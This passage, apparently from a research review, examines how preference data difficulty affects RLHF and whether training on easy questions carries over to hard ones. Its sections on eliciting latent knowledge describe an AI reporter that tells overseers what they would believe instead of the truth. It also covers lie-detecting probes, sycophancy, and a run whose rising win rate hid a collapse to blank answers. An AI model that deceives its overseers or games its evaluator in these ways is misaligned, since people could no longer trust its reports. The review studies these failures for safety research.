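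These results are a good reason to keep close pairs, but they give little evidence about whether a doubtful *judgement* is worth having. MixDPO trains the model to imitate the preferred answer in each close pair. Because the two answers have almost the same rating, the rejected one might have worked as well, and nobody would have needed to compare them. Training on the rejected answers from the same pairs instead would test this. If it worked equally well, the preference labels on those pairs added nothing.

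### Training on the hardest tenth

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, did nearly the opposite of Gao and colleagues. They used a version of Llama 3 already trained with DPO to calculate the implicit reward gap for each labelled pair, then trained other models on only the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps.

They justify this with an argument about near ties. Among pairs where the implied gap agrees with the label or is zero, DPO updates a model most strongly when the gap is zero, which is also where the comparison's outcome is least predictable. But their method ranks gaps by signed value, so a gap of −3 comes before a gap of 0, and it first takes pairs where the selecting model prefers the rejected answer. If that model disagreed with a third of the labels, about how often the reward models of Zhang and colleagues failed to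 match individual raters, the lowest-ranked tenth of pairs would consist entirely of disagreements and contain few near ties, if any.

Qi and colleagues tested the selection on five datasets, including two with human labels, SHP and Anthropic's comparisons of chatbot responses. They trained a small reward model (Gemma 2 2B) on each selection and measured how often it picked the better answer on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models:

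| Dataset | Labels from | Hardest tenth | Random tenth | All pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SHP | People | 70.6% | 68.8% | 70.1% |
| Anthropic | People | 70.5% | 68.0% | 71.1% |
| Skywork | Automated | 75.9% | 71.9% | 78.1% |
| UltraFeedback | Automated | 73.3% | 70.2% | 73.9% |
| RLHFlow | Automated | 75.2% | 73.9% | 75.6% |

The hardest tenth of the pairs beat a random tenth every time and came close to the full dataset. It also did well in DPO training of an 8-billion-parameter model. On UltraFeedback, the length-controlled win rate was 18.4% with either the hardest tenth or all the pairs, and 17.5% with a random tenth.

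The averages hide weak results on reasoning, one of the four parts of RewardBench. With the Skywork data, a reward model trained on the hardest tenth of the pairs scored 61% on reasoning, compared with 63% for a random tenth and 84% for all the pairs. Training on the hardest tenth also led to lower reasoning scores than training on a random tenth for SHP and RLHFlow. On safety, it led to higher scores for all four datasets for which Qi and colleagues give separate results.

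The same pairs have a low implied gap and a high validation loss, because the loss is calculated from the gap, so this conflict is more than a difference in terminology. If the pairs that models get wrong were harmful in themselves, training on only the worst tenth should have produced poor results.

The two groups used different models to find the hard pairs. Gao and colleagues used models trained on only half of the dataset, while Qi and colleagues used a model that had been through extensive preference training. The pairs that a well-trained model still gets wrong may more often be misleading in instructive ways, such as when a correct answer looks worse than the alternative. That would fit the results on RewardBench's tricky chat questions, where training on the hardest tenth of pairs beat training on a random tenth for all four datasets. This explanation is only a guess, because the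 groups also trained different models with different settings.

Qi and colleagues compared their method with one they credit to Gao and colleagues, and theirs did better. However, they describe the other method as choosing pairs with wide margins and low reward-model uncertainty, which isn't how the original works, and they kept only a tenth of the data for it instead of half. A fair test would train the same model on both selections.

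Neither method would save raters any time, because each can identify a hard pair only after raters have labeled it. The methods can help a developer decide which answers to use, but they can't help choose the questions beforehand.

### Choosing pairs before anyone labels them

A developer deciding which questions to ask has to predict which pairs of answers will be useful. Melikidze and colleagues used their ActiveUltraFeedback system to compare several ways of choosing pairs on the same prompts. They used each dataset to train an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows an AI judge's average ratings of the two answers in each pair, from 1 to 5, and the gains over the starting model in percentage points. The DPO gain is an average over four benchmarks.

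| How the pair was chosen | Better answer | Worse answer | Gain from DPO | Gain for the reward model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 4.5 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Two answers that are both likely to be the best | 4.9 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| The comparison with the most uncertain result | 3.7 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| One answer likely to be the best, one likely to be the worst | 4.8 | 2.0 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
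| The widest gap that is still plausible | 4.7 | 2.1 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| The same small and large model every time | 4.5 | 2.9 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

By the researchers' estimate, differences of less than 0.8 points for DPO or 2 points for the reward model could be noise.

Methods that pair two strong answers come from research on finding the best option with few comparisons. They found excellent answers, but the answers in each pair were too similar in quality to teach the model much, and these methods did worse than picking pairs at random. Models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from the two methods that look for wide gaps in quality beat models trained on 60,000 randomly chosen pairs.

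This is the best support here for asking easy questions, at least for DPO. Near ties look more useful in the theory of informative comparisons, but that theory is about how precisely answers can determine a few weights, given a correct model of the rater's mistakes. At the start of DPO, the implied reward gap is zero for every pair, so a label that is little better than a coin flip counts as much as a reliable one. A language model also has billions of parameters that can fit the errors.

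The result depends partly on the training method. With IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, random pairs and pairs of strong answers worked very well, but only with large datasets. Choosing the most uncertain comparisons worked poorly for DPO but fine for training a reward model.

The last row of the table shows the risk of asking only one kind of easy question. All the pairs came from the same two Qwen models, one about 50 times as large as the other, and the method assumed that the larger model's answer was better. DPO worked very well on these pairs, but the reward model trained on them gained only 10 points, far less than with random pairs. Melikidze and colleagues blame the lack of variety. A reward model could do well on such data by recognising the larger model's style, without learning what makes an answer good.

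*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reached a less encouraging conclusion about selection in general. In each round of the experiments, a model wrote several answers to each prompt, an AI judge labelled some pairs of answers, and DPO updated the model. The paper compared random pairs with active selection for four models of up to 7 billion parameters, using prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions.

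Active selection gave no consistent gain in win rate. With GPT-5-mini as the judge on the harmlessness prompts, random pairs did better for all three models tested:

| Model | Win rate with random pairs | Win rate with selected pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Gemma 2B | 68.5% | 65.1% |

A win means the judge preferred the trained model's answer to the answer the model gave before DPO. Selection also took about 20 times as long, at 181 seconds per cycle instead of 9. That would matter less if people supplied the labels, since their time would probably cost more than the extra computing.

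Oh and colleagues tested uncertain prompts combined with clear comparisons, so their result doesn't show whether near ties are worth seeking. Their selector first chose the prompts for which the model's output was most uncertain, then took the pairs of answers to those prompts with the largest implied reward gaps. They note that they tried only this form of active selection.

Selection did help where training was fragile. When Gemma 2B trained on the harmlessness prompts with Beaver, a reward model built for safety, random pairs lowered its accuracy on general benchmarks by an average of 9.6 points over three runs. With selected pairs, its accuracy hardly changed. The random runs varied so much (a standard deviation of 15.9 points) that one of them probably collapsed while the others were fine. A weaker judge, DeBERTa, produced similar collapses in Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and selection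 again prevented them. With stronger judges, random pairs did little damage of this kind.

### Five measures of difficulty

| Study | What the measure picks out | Needs labels or ratings first? | What the researchers did | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gao and colleagues | Pairs whose labels models predict badly | Yes | Dropped them | Higher win rates, worse mathematics |
| Pang and colleagues | Pairs with nearly equal AI ratings | Yes | Imitated the preferred answers | Better on most tests, worse on one |
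| Qi and colleagues | Pairs where an already trained model leans most strongly against the label | Yes | Trained on them alone | Better than random pairs, close to the full data |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Pairs of strong answers, or pairs with uncertain results | No | Sought them out, and compared them with wide gaps | Wide gaps did best |
| Oh and colleagues | Prompts that the model is unsure how to answer | No | Sought them out, then took the widest gaps | No consistent gain over random pairs |

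Only Pang and colleagues and Melikidze and colleagues tested near ties directly. Both found that ordinary DPO learns less from near ties than from clear comparisons. The sharpest disagreement in the table is over whether to drop the hardest half of comparisons or train on the hardest tenth, and it mostly concerns pairs where a model's ranking contradicts the label.

Validation loss and the gap between GPT-4's ratings can also disagree about how hard a pair is. Gao and colleagues sorted their pairs into easy, medium and difficult groups by validation loss and found that the rating gaps overlapped heavily across the groups. Pang and colleagues, though, report a clear correlation between the two measures. A filter based on one would at best be a rough substitute for a filter based on the other.

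None of these experiments sorted near ties by how much the two answers differ, although in theory that largely determines how informative a near tie is. Pang and colleagues came closest. They used a language model to measure how much the answers in each pair differed in meaning, and found that pairs with close ratings tended to differ more. They suspect a fault in the measure. If the measure was right, many of the near ties in UltraFeedback are between quite different answers that get the same overall rating, for instance because one is more truthful and the other more helpful. A model couldn't learn from a single overall preference which of those qualities had decided it.

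### What the win rates leave out

AI models supplied most of the labels in these experiments and judged most of the results. That makes the studies affordable, but when an AI judge rates two responses closely, a person wouldn't necessarily be unsure which is better. Zhang and colleagues found that AI judges can be decisive where people are split. AI judges can also get a sum wrong that a person would check, and they don't get tired or careless after a hundred close comparisons. The two human-labelled datasets used by Qi and colleagues are an exception, but even there, difficulty was defined by a model's predictions. The experiments therefore test the second premise only indirectly, by showing what happens when a developer filters comparisons by how difficult they are for a model rather than for a rater.

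A rising win rate can even accompany a complete failure. In one of the collapsed runs with Gemma 2B and the Beaver judge, Oh and colleagues followed the model's answers to 16 prompts:

| Training step | Average length in characters | Blank answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 206 | 0 of 16 |
| 100 | 97 | 1 of 16 |
| 200 | 59 | 10 of 16 |
| 300 | 4 | 15 of 16 |
| 500 and later | 0 | 16 of 16 |

By the end, the judge preferred the trained model more than 70% of the time, presumably because a blank answer contains nothing harmful. Anyone who read the answers would have noticed the problem at once, but the win rate alone made the training look like a success.

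Rarer failures are harder to notice. Suppose that dropping hard pairs doubles the share of seriously harmful answers from 1% to 2%. On AlpacaEval 2's 805 prompts, that means about eight more harmful answers. A model that won only 15% of its comparisons, as several of these models did, would have lost most of those eight anyway, so its win rate would fall by only about 0.15 percentage points. The standard errors that Pang and colleagues report for Llama 3 are mostly between 1 and 2 points, so the filter could still appear to improve the model.

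## Whether lessons from easy questions carry over to hard ones

A developer who asks raters only easy questions will still use the trained system on hard ones. The confidence rule is safe only if what the system learns from confident answers also holds for questions the raters were not asked, which is the rule's third premise. Experiments support this premise fairly well for skill, such as answering harder exam questions correctly, but much less well for honesty, because a system can learn to say what people would believe instead of what is true, and on easy questions the two are the same.

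### The diamond and the camera

The best-known version of this worry comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. The report describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a plan for operating the machinery and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, and the system carries out plans whose videos they would like. Many plans are far too complicated for people to follow, and a plan that lets a thief swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera can produce the same reassuring video as one that keeps the diamond safe.

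To predict that the camera will still show a diamond after the theft, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. This is latent knowledge, information that the system uses but that doesn't appear in its ordinary output. The developer could try to extract it by adding a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

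Christiano and his co-authors first consider training the reporter only on scenes simple enough for people to be very confident of the answer, which is in effect the confidence rule. The developer hopes the reporter will also answer honestly about scenes people can't follow. A weak AI could operate the vault for the training scenes, sometimes tampering with the camera so clumsily that anyone would notice.

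But two very different reporters would perform perfectly in this training. One, the direct translator, finds the predictor's information about the diamond and puts it into words. The other, the human simulator, works out what a person would conclude from the video and the plan, and gives that as its answer.

| What happens | What people conclude | Direct translator | Human simulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
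| Nobody touches the diamond | It's there | There | There |
| A thief carries it off in full view | It's gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief steals it behind a crooked photograph taped over the lens | It's gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief steals it while feeding the camera a flawless fake | It's there | Gone | There |

The training scenes look like the first three rows. Adding more of them wouldn't help, because both reporters would get them all right. The reporters give different answers only on the last kind of scene, which nobody can label correctly by watching the video.

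Wrong labels make things worse by favouring the human simulator. Suppose the developer trains on 1,000 questions and people are confidently wrong about 20 of them. The simulator matches all 1,000 labels, while the direct translator matches 980. Suppose instead that people get all the easy questions right, and the developer adds 20 scenes that would fool a viewer and labels them with what really happened. Training then favours the translator, because the simulator gets those 20 wrong.

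So the confidence rule helps by keeping out many of the wrong labels that would reward a system for simulating people, though not the ones raters are sure about. But it also keeps out the questions that could distinguish a simulator from a translator.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, stated this argument mathematically. They call an answer truthful if it matches the facts, and honest if it matches the system's best guess. In one example, an engineer labels code as correct or incorrect, and a system learns from the labels. Even if every label is right, the system could learn either to predict whether code works or to predict what the engineer would say. The two predictions differ only on code whose bugs are too subtle for the engineer to find.

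They proved that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, every system that scores as well as possible gives the evaluator's verdict instead of an honest answer. They also proved that if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, a training method with no preference among top-scoring systems may produce either an honest system or one that simulates the evaluator.

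The first result gives developers a good reason to leave out questions that raters get wrong in predictable ways. The second means that leaving them out doesn't guarantee honesty, but it doesn't establish how likely a dishonest system is. It also doesn't apply if something else about the training method favors honest systems.

### Giving training a reason to prefer honesty

Christiano and colleagues looked for such a reason. They treated the problem as a game in which one player proposes a training method and the other tries to describe a coherent situation in which it fails. They rejected a method if they found even one such situation, however unlikely. Their counterexamples therefore show that a method isn't guaranteed to work, not that it would usually fail. They thought it plausible that simple training on easy questions would work, because translating what the predictor already represents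 may be the most natural way to answer.

One reason to expect lessons from easy questions to carry over is that a translator may be simpler than a human simulator. The simulator needs a model of how people reason about everything in the video, whereas the translator only needs to locate the relevant facts in the predictor. If training favours simple solutions, it should produce the translator. But if the predictor represents the world as atoms, with nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "room", translating its information into an answer could be very complicated. The translation may also keep getting harder as the predictor grows, while a human simulator stays about as complicated as a human. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's short announcement of the work, describes this mapping between an AI's model of the world and a person's as the core difficulty.

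There is some evidence that simplicity helps in practice. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which neural networks learnt simple patterns first, and research in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels corrected some, but not all, of the weaker model's mistakes. Mistakes that follow a simple rule, such as agreeing with the user, are the most likely to survive, because copying the rule is an easy way to score well.

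A developer could also penalise slow reporters, because the predictor has already done most of the calculations a translator needs, while a simulator has to run through a person's reasoning. The developer could also reward the reporter for answering from an early stage of the predictor's calculations, before the predictor has worked out what the final video will look like. Christiano and colleagues found a shortcut that would defeat this. Suppose a skilled thief first rigs the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, it is already certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, even though the theft hasn't happened yet. A reporter that answers "safe" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so would be faster than an honest one, but its answer in this case would be wrong.

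Checking the reporter's answers for consistency looks more promising. If the reporter describes tampering in one scene but not in a nearly identical one where it is harder to see, the reporter is probably simulating people. Keeping false answers consistent across a huge number of possible scenes might take more work than answering truthfully. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists, but they say their argument for this is far from conclusive.

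The remaining approach is to find better questions. Someone could operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the scene. If the camera software has a hundred weaknesses, the operator might exploit the ninth while a viewer checks three others and concludes that nothing is wrong. The operator's label would then count against a reporter that simulates the viewer. But a reporter that applied human knowledge more thoroughly, checking all hundred weaknesses, would match the operator's labels too. It would fail only when the AI used a trick that relied on physics no human understands. AI assistants could teach people more physics, which would shrink the gap but might not close it. Christiano and colleagues believe that debate and similar scalable oversight methods wouldn't solve the problem in the worst case, even if they worked as intended.

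For ordinary systems, the operator's labels would still be a big improvement. But the confidence rule is ambiguous about whose confidence counts, because the operator is certain about a scene that would fool the viewer. A rule based on the viewer's confidence would at best discard the scene and at worst keep it with the wrong label, while one based on the operator's confidence would keep it with the right label.

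### Looking inside the model

These methods are all meant to change what training favours. A developer can also examine a model's internal activity, usually with a probe, which is a simple formula that turns the numbers inside the model into an answer.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) tested this on models that could give the right answer but didn't always do so. The researchers fine-tuned each of eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions with two possible answers. The models learnt to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when the name was Bob. On addition problems, for example, a model would accept a sum under Bob's name only if the first digit was one too high.

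The researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, under Alice's name, and tested them on the hardest quarter, under Bob's. The best kind of probe recovered 75% of the gap between following Bob's mistakes and following the truth. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one, was about 0.79, compared with 0.53 for Bob's answers and 0.87 for a probe trained on correct answers. Results varied a lot by subject, and on science questions the probe recovered only 40% of the gap.

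They also tried a detector that learns what the model's internal activity normally looks like on Alice's easy questions and flags anything unusual, without trying to determine which answers are true. It could tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of 0.95. This may be enough for a safety check, since the overseers would know which answers to distrust.

These are good results, but the problem was easier than the one in the vault. Bob makes mistakes on easy questions as well as hard ones, so a probe that always gave Bob's answers would have contradicted its training labels. The labels were consistent both with a probe that tracked the truth and with one that tracked whatever the model was about to output, and the trained probe mostly tracked the truth. In the vault, a human simulator would match every training label. The models had also learnt to answer correctly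 as Alice, which made them more likely to represent the truth clearly.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, ran harder tests on probes trained on easy labelled statements comparing two numbers, and on several methods that use no correct labels. One test paired right and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. The researchers picked one solution in each pair at random and changed the prompt so that a character agreed with it. This lowered accuracy by more than ten percentage points for most methods. For most methods, extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two.

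The size of the drop caused by a character's agreement matters for the vault problem, because it suggests these methods can pick up what somebody believes instead of what is true. Similarly, when the prompt asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct, nearly every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

The probe trained on number comparisons also distinguished malicious computer commands from safe ones surprisingly well, with an AUROC of 0.87 in a 70-billion-parameter model. In an 8-billion-parameter model, its AUROC was only 0.67, although another method reached 0.75 on the same model with a balanced set of examples. So a simple lesson can carry over to a very different task, but it is hard to predict when it will.

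A probe's confidence doesn't help much with that prediction either. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. The methods were about as confident on the opinions as on the mathematics, so a developer couldn't have used that confidence to see where the transfer stopped.

*Did you lie?* (2026) describes a newer kind of probe, used when a model is asked whether it lied in its last message. The probe reads the model's internal activity at the point where it answers yes or no, instead of relying on the answer itself. Its median balanced accuracy was 0.82. This is the average of the share of lies it flagged and the share of honest answers it passed, so guessing would give 0.5. The researchers had set the probe to flag 1% of a collection of ordinary answers. If it also flagged 1% of the honest answers in the test, it caught about 65%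 of the lies. Asking instead whether the answer was honest or truthful lowered the median to 0.79.

Probes give a developer information that the model's answers don't, and the theorem of Friedl and colleagues doesn't rule out methods that use it. But if the developer chooses a probe using only easy examples, the earlier ambiguity remains. Several patterns inside the model may fit all the easy answers, and the developer can't tell from those answers which pattern will also match the correct answers to hard questions.

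### How far skill carries

Most research on easy-to-hard generalisation asks a simpler question, which is whether training on easy problems helps a model get harder ones right. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) found that it often does. They measured

share of the gap recovered = (accuracy after easy training − accuracy without training) / (accuracy after hard training − accuracy without training)

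with all three accuracies taken on hard questions. If a model scores 50% without training, 60% after training on hard questions and 58% after training on easy ones, the share is 8/10, or 80%.

The researchers used school and university science questions, general knowledge and mathematics word problems. They defined difficulty in several ways, including school grade, experts' ratings and the number of reasoning steps. With only eight to ten easy worked examples in the prompt, the language model Llama 2 70B recovered 70% to 100% of the gap.

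Easy data could even be a better use of a labeling budget than hard data. When Hase and colleagues assumed that a hard example costs twice as much to label as an easy one, spending the budget on easy examples gave better results on hard questions more often than not. On the university science questions, easy data also gave better results when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. These findings are the best argument for the confidence rule as a way to save money, since the rule is meant to produce cheap data with few errors.

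The effect weakened when the examples were much easier than the test questions. On university science questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples 57%. Hase and colleagues think that easy examples bring out knowledge a model has from earlier training, rather than teaching it anything new. They couldn't rule out that the models had seen some of the test questions before.

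Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, were less encouraging. They worked out how hard each question is for AI models from the public results of more than 4,000 models on each of six datasets. Their formula comes from educational testing:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−(model's ability − question's difficulty)))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to a model's ability and a question's difficulty instead of to two outputs, so a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty answers correctly half the time.

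The researchers sorted each dataset into ten equal bins from easiest to hardest. Then they fine-tuned seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one bin at a time and tested them on the other nine. Training mostly helped on bins of similar difficulty. As the gap widened, the benefit shrank, and sometimes the model did worse than before training. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, a model trained on the easiest bin did well on nearby bins, but its performance dropped quickly from about the middle of the difficulty range upwards.

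Transfer from hard questions to easy ones was also poor. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks, models trained on the hardest questions got worse at easy ones. Training at any difficulty level made almost no difference to performance on school science questions, while mathematics word problems showed moderate transfer in one family of models and hardly any in the other.

The smallest dataset has 756 questions, or about 76 per bin, so the accuracy measured in each bin can be off by about 11 percentage points. MMLU-Pro's results deserve more weight because it has about 1,200 questions per bin, which brings the uncertainty below three points.

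The two studies also make different comparisons. Kordi and colleagues compared each trained model with the same model before training, while Hase and colleagues compared easy training with hard training. If neither kind of training helps much, easy data can look useless in the first comparison and nearly as good as hard data in the second. Both studies used models that are small or old by current standards, though Kordi and colleagues saw much the same pattern at every size they tried.

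### Easy for whom?

Kordi and colleagues give several possible reasons for the disagreement, including their finer division of difficulty, their wider range of tests, and the fact that earlier studies often relied on human judgements of difficulty. Kordi and colleagues compared their model-based scores with human measures such as school grade, question length and the number of reasoning steps, and found little connection for most of them. The highest correlations were 0.56, for answer length in a set of competition mathematics problems, and 0.49, for the number of steps in school word problems. But each of these measures had a negative correlation with model difficulty in another dataset, −0.08 for the number of steps in the competition problems and −0.28 for answer length in MMLU-Pro.

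A set of questions that people find easy will therefore contain many that models find hard. This might explain the good results of Hase and colleagues, whose "easy" examples may have covered much of the range of difficulty for models.

It also makes the findings of Kordi and colleagues weaker evidence against the confidence rule than they first appear. The rule selects questions by how easy they are for people, not for models, so a developer who follows it may still give a model plenty of demanding practice. The human measures of difficulty used by Hase and colleagues are closer to the rule's criterion, although neither group asked people how confident they were. But the rule leaves out whatever people find hard, and if raters miss a certain kind of flaw, practice on problems that only models find hard won't teach a model to avoid it.

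### When the type of feedback matters more

How well skills transfer between easy and hard problems also depends on how the model learns. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports a reinforcement learning experiment with five levels of difficulty. Models trained on the two hardest levels could still solve simple tasks and did best overall, while models trained on easier problems failed to generalise to harder ones. The result for easy training agrees with Kordi and colleagues' findings, but the result for hard training does not, perhaps because they fine-tuned models on worked answers rather than using reinforcement learning.

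*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (Li, Kong and colleagues, 2026) studies a method in which a student model writes its own solution and a teacher model gives feedback on every word. The difficulty of the training problems barely mattered. Students reached nearly the same accuracy whether they trained on 25,000 mathematics problems that the teacher always solved, 25,000 that it never solved, or 25,000 chosen at random. Training on primary-school problems alone still gave more than 80% of the usual improvement. The students seem to have learned the teacher's way of reasoning rather than its answers.

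Raters can't give feedback that detailed, since a comparison provides at most one bit of information. There is also no trusted teacher for work that no one can do. Li and colleagues show that easy problems can be enough to pass on a skill the teacher already has.

Evidence about reward models is more directly relevant to RLHF. According to Kordi and colleagues, Zhiqing Sun and colleagues found in a 2024 paper that language models fine-tuned on easy problems don't necessarily do well on harder ones, but that reward models can. Reward models may have this advantage because checking an answer is often easier than producing it. A developer might use a reward model trained on easy problems to guide a system through hard ones.

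### Why exam results can't settle the question of honesty

In all of these experiments on skill, the researchers knew the right answers because some human had worked them out. A model that simulated a competent expert would therefore score as well on the hard questions as one that reported its own best guess. Even if training on easy questions recovered 100% of the gap every time, the result wouldn't show which of the two the model had learnt to do.

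To tell whether a model has learnt to report what it knows or to simulate the people who supplied its training answers, researchers need questions that the model has the information to answer correctly but those people would get wrong. Suppose non-experts supply confident, correct answers for training, and the researchers then test the model on 100 harder questions that specialists have answered. If the non-experts would get 40 of these wrong, a model that simulates them would score 60, while a model that reports what it knows could score up to 100. If the model scored 75, the researchers would still have to find out whether its 25 mistakes came from ignorance or from imitating people, for instance by checking whether non-experts make the same mistakes.

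Skill and honesty can also fail in different ways. In Kordi and colleagues' results, skill generally declined as the gap in difficulty grew, so a developer who tested several levels would see the decline coming. A developer might get no such warning from a human simulator. It would be right wherever people are right and go wrong only where they could no longer tell, so its accuracy would stay near 100% on all the questions people can check.

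### When nobody can grade the real task

Bowkis and colleagues describe a general form of this difficulty. They distinguish the true task, what the developer wants a system to do, from a training proxy, a related task that is easier to train for. For example, the true task might be to design an experiment that reveals whether an AI model is being honest, and the proxy might be to predict the results of existing honesty tests. A system that got good at the proxy might well learn what drives a model's behaviour. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty reliably, the system will mainly have learnt to predict their results.

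Under the confidence rule, the questions raters can answer confidently serve as a proxy for the harder ones. A developer can measure how well performance carries over to the harder questions only by grading some attempts at them. If people could grade those attempts, they might not need the proxy. The rule deliberately excludes those grades, and without them the developer has to assume that performance carries over.

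Optimists sometimes point out that AI models already do well at tasks without clear marking schemes, such as writing, and expect further training on checkable problems to carry over to everything else. Bowkis and colleagues reply that writing is a poor test of this idea because developers have been able to train models directly on people's judgements of it. People can make those judgements fairly reliably even though they can't define what makes writing good.

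They see two ways to validate a proxy. Researchers could learn enough about how models generalise to predict the result without grading the true task, or they could get better at grading it, for example by splitting it into parts that people can judge. The second way still requires asking hard questions, although a sample might be enough. They again suggest practising the first way on problems solved too recently for a model to have learnt the results. Researchers would have more of these problems to choose from if they used older models.

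A failure of this kind could go unnoticed for a long time. Canavan and colleagues give the example of a method for detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. Nobody could test the method on real cases, so people might discover its weaknesses only after something had gone badly wrong.

### Telling the model how good the feedback is

Evaluation-conditioned training is meant to produce good behaviour from flawed feedback by describing the flaws to the model. During training, each prompt describes whoever is judging the answer. In deployment, the developer describes a better judge than any in the training prompts. Harris and colleagues hope the model can use its existing knowledge to work out what such a judge would want.

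Their first experiment used news articles deliberately written with a strong or moderate progressive or conservative bias. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the articles with no labels, with correct labels for each article's bias, and with the labels shuffled. Then they asked each model for unbiased articles and had another language model grade whether the articles treated opposing sides evenly.

| Training | Even-handed responses |
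| --- | --- |
| No labels | 49.8% |
| Shuffled labels | 49.4% |
| Correct labels | 64.8% |
| The original model, not trained on the articles | 82.0% |

The correct labels raised even-handedness by 15 percentage points. Shuffled labels made no difference, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the gain. The method reduced the damage from biased data but didn't eliminate it, since the original model still did better than any of the trained ones, although it also refused more often.

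The second experiment was about flattery. The model saw one-digit additions with a user's answer and had to say whether the answer was correct. It earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer, and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for agreeing with one, depending on how suggestible the judge was. With the most suggestible judges, agreeing with a wrong answer earned more points than rejecting it. The prompt specified how suggestible the judge was, and in the final test it specified a judge who wasn't suggestible at all.

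The model trained with the labels wrongly agreed 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without them and 47.4% for the original model. Accuracy was 73.8% with the labels and 51.5% without them. However, these averages combine six training runs that worked well and three that failed. Harris and colleagues used a different random starting point for each run.

Both tests used only questions that people could answer, and both required a fairly short step beyond the training. An unbiased judge falls between the progressive and conservative ones that the model had already seen. In the arithmetic task, many of the training judges already rewarded truth more than flattery, so the model had practised the right behaviour with a label much like the final one.

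For the vault, the developer would want to ask for the verdict of a judge who can't be fooled by a camera. A model could respond by using everything the predictor represents about the diamond, or by giving the verdict of an unusually careful person watching the same video. Labels that compare weaker judges with stronger ones give some information for training the model to respond in the first way rather than the second. But to write accurate labels, the developer has to know how each judge goes wrong, and in the cases that matter most, nobody has noticed the mistake.

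## Whether serious failures gather in the hard cases

The fourth premise is that the questions left out contain no more than their share of serious failures. A direct test would need a large sample of an AI system's outputs, with raters' confidence about each one and a reliable verdict on whether it was seriously bad. The closest large study uses disagreement among AI models as a proxy for raters' doubt, and breaches of a developer's written rules as a proxy for serious failures.

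### Disagreement between models and broken rules

Some AI companies publish model specifications, which set out how their models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for requests that these specifications handle badly. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They then had language models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other, including versions that push hard towards one side. This produced more than 410,000 scenarios, about 300,000 of them different enough from each other to draw different behaviour. In one, a user who is about to address a company board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely save 50% on IT costs.

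Twelve models answered the requests: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, and one each from Google and xAI. For each request, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible answers for each of the two values, from 0 (extremely opposed to it) to 6 (extremely in favour). A language model then matched the twelve real answers to these descriptions. The disagreement score is the standard deviation of the models' scores on whichever value divides them more. For example, if five models score 4, 4, 4, 3 and 3, disagreement is about 0.5, while scores of 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1 put it at about 2. The researchers counted 1.5 or more as high, which requires at least two models to be three or more points apart. In over 220,000 scenarios, at least one pair of models differed significantly, and in over 70,000, most models diverged substantially.

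The five OpenAI models are supposed to follow the same published rules, OpenAI's Model Spec. Three AI evaluators (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) received the whole document and judged whether each answer complied. An answer failed if at least two evaluators called it non-compliant or ambiguous. Here are the results for 1,000 scenarios of each kind:

| | Random scenarios | High disagreement among all twelve models | High disagreement among the OpenAI models |
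| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All five OpenAI models passed | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| At least one failed | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| All five failed | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

Five very different answers are more likely to include a bad one, which partly explains the middle row. But joint failure was also more common when the models disagreed. When the researchers sampled scenarios at different levels of disagreement among the OpenAI models, all five failed in 9.7% of those with high disagreement and 0.7% of those with low disagreement. Variety alone should have had the opposite effect, because very different answers are also more likely to include a good one.

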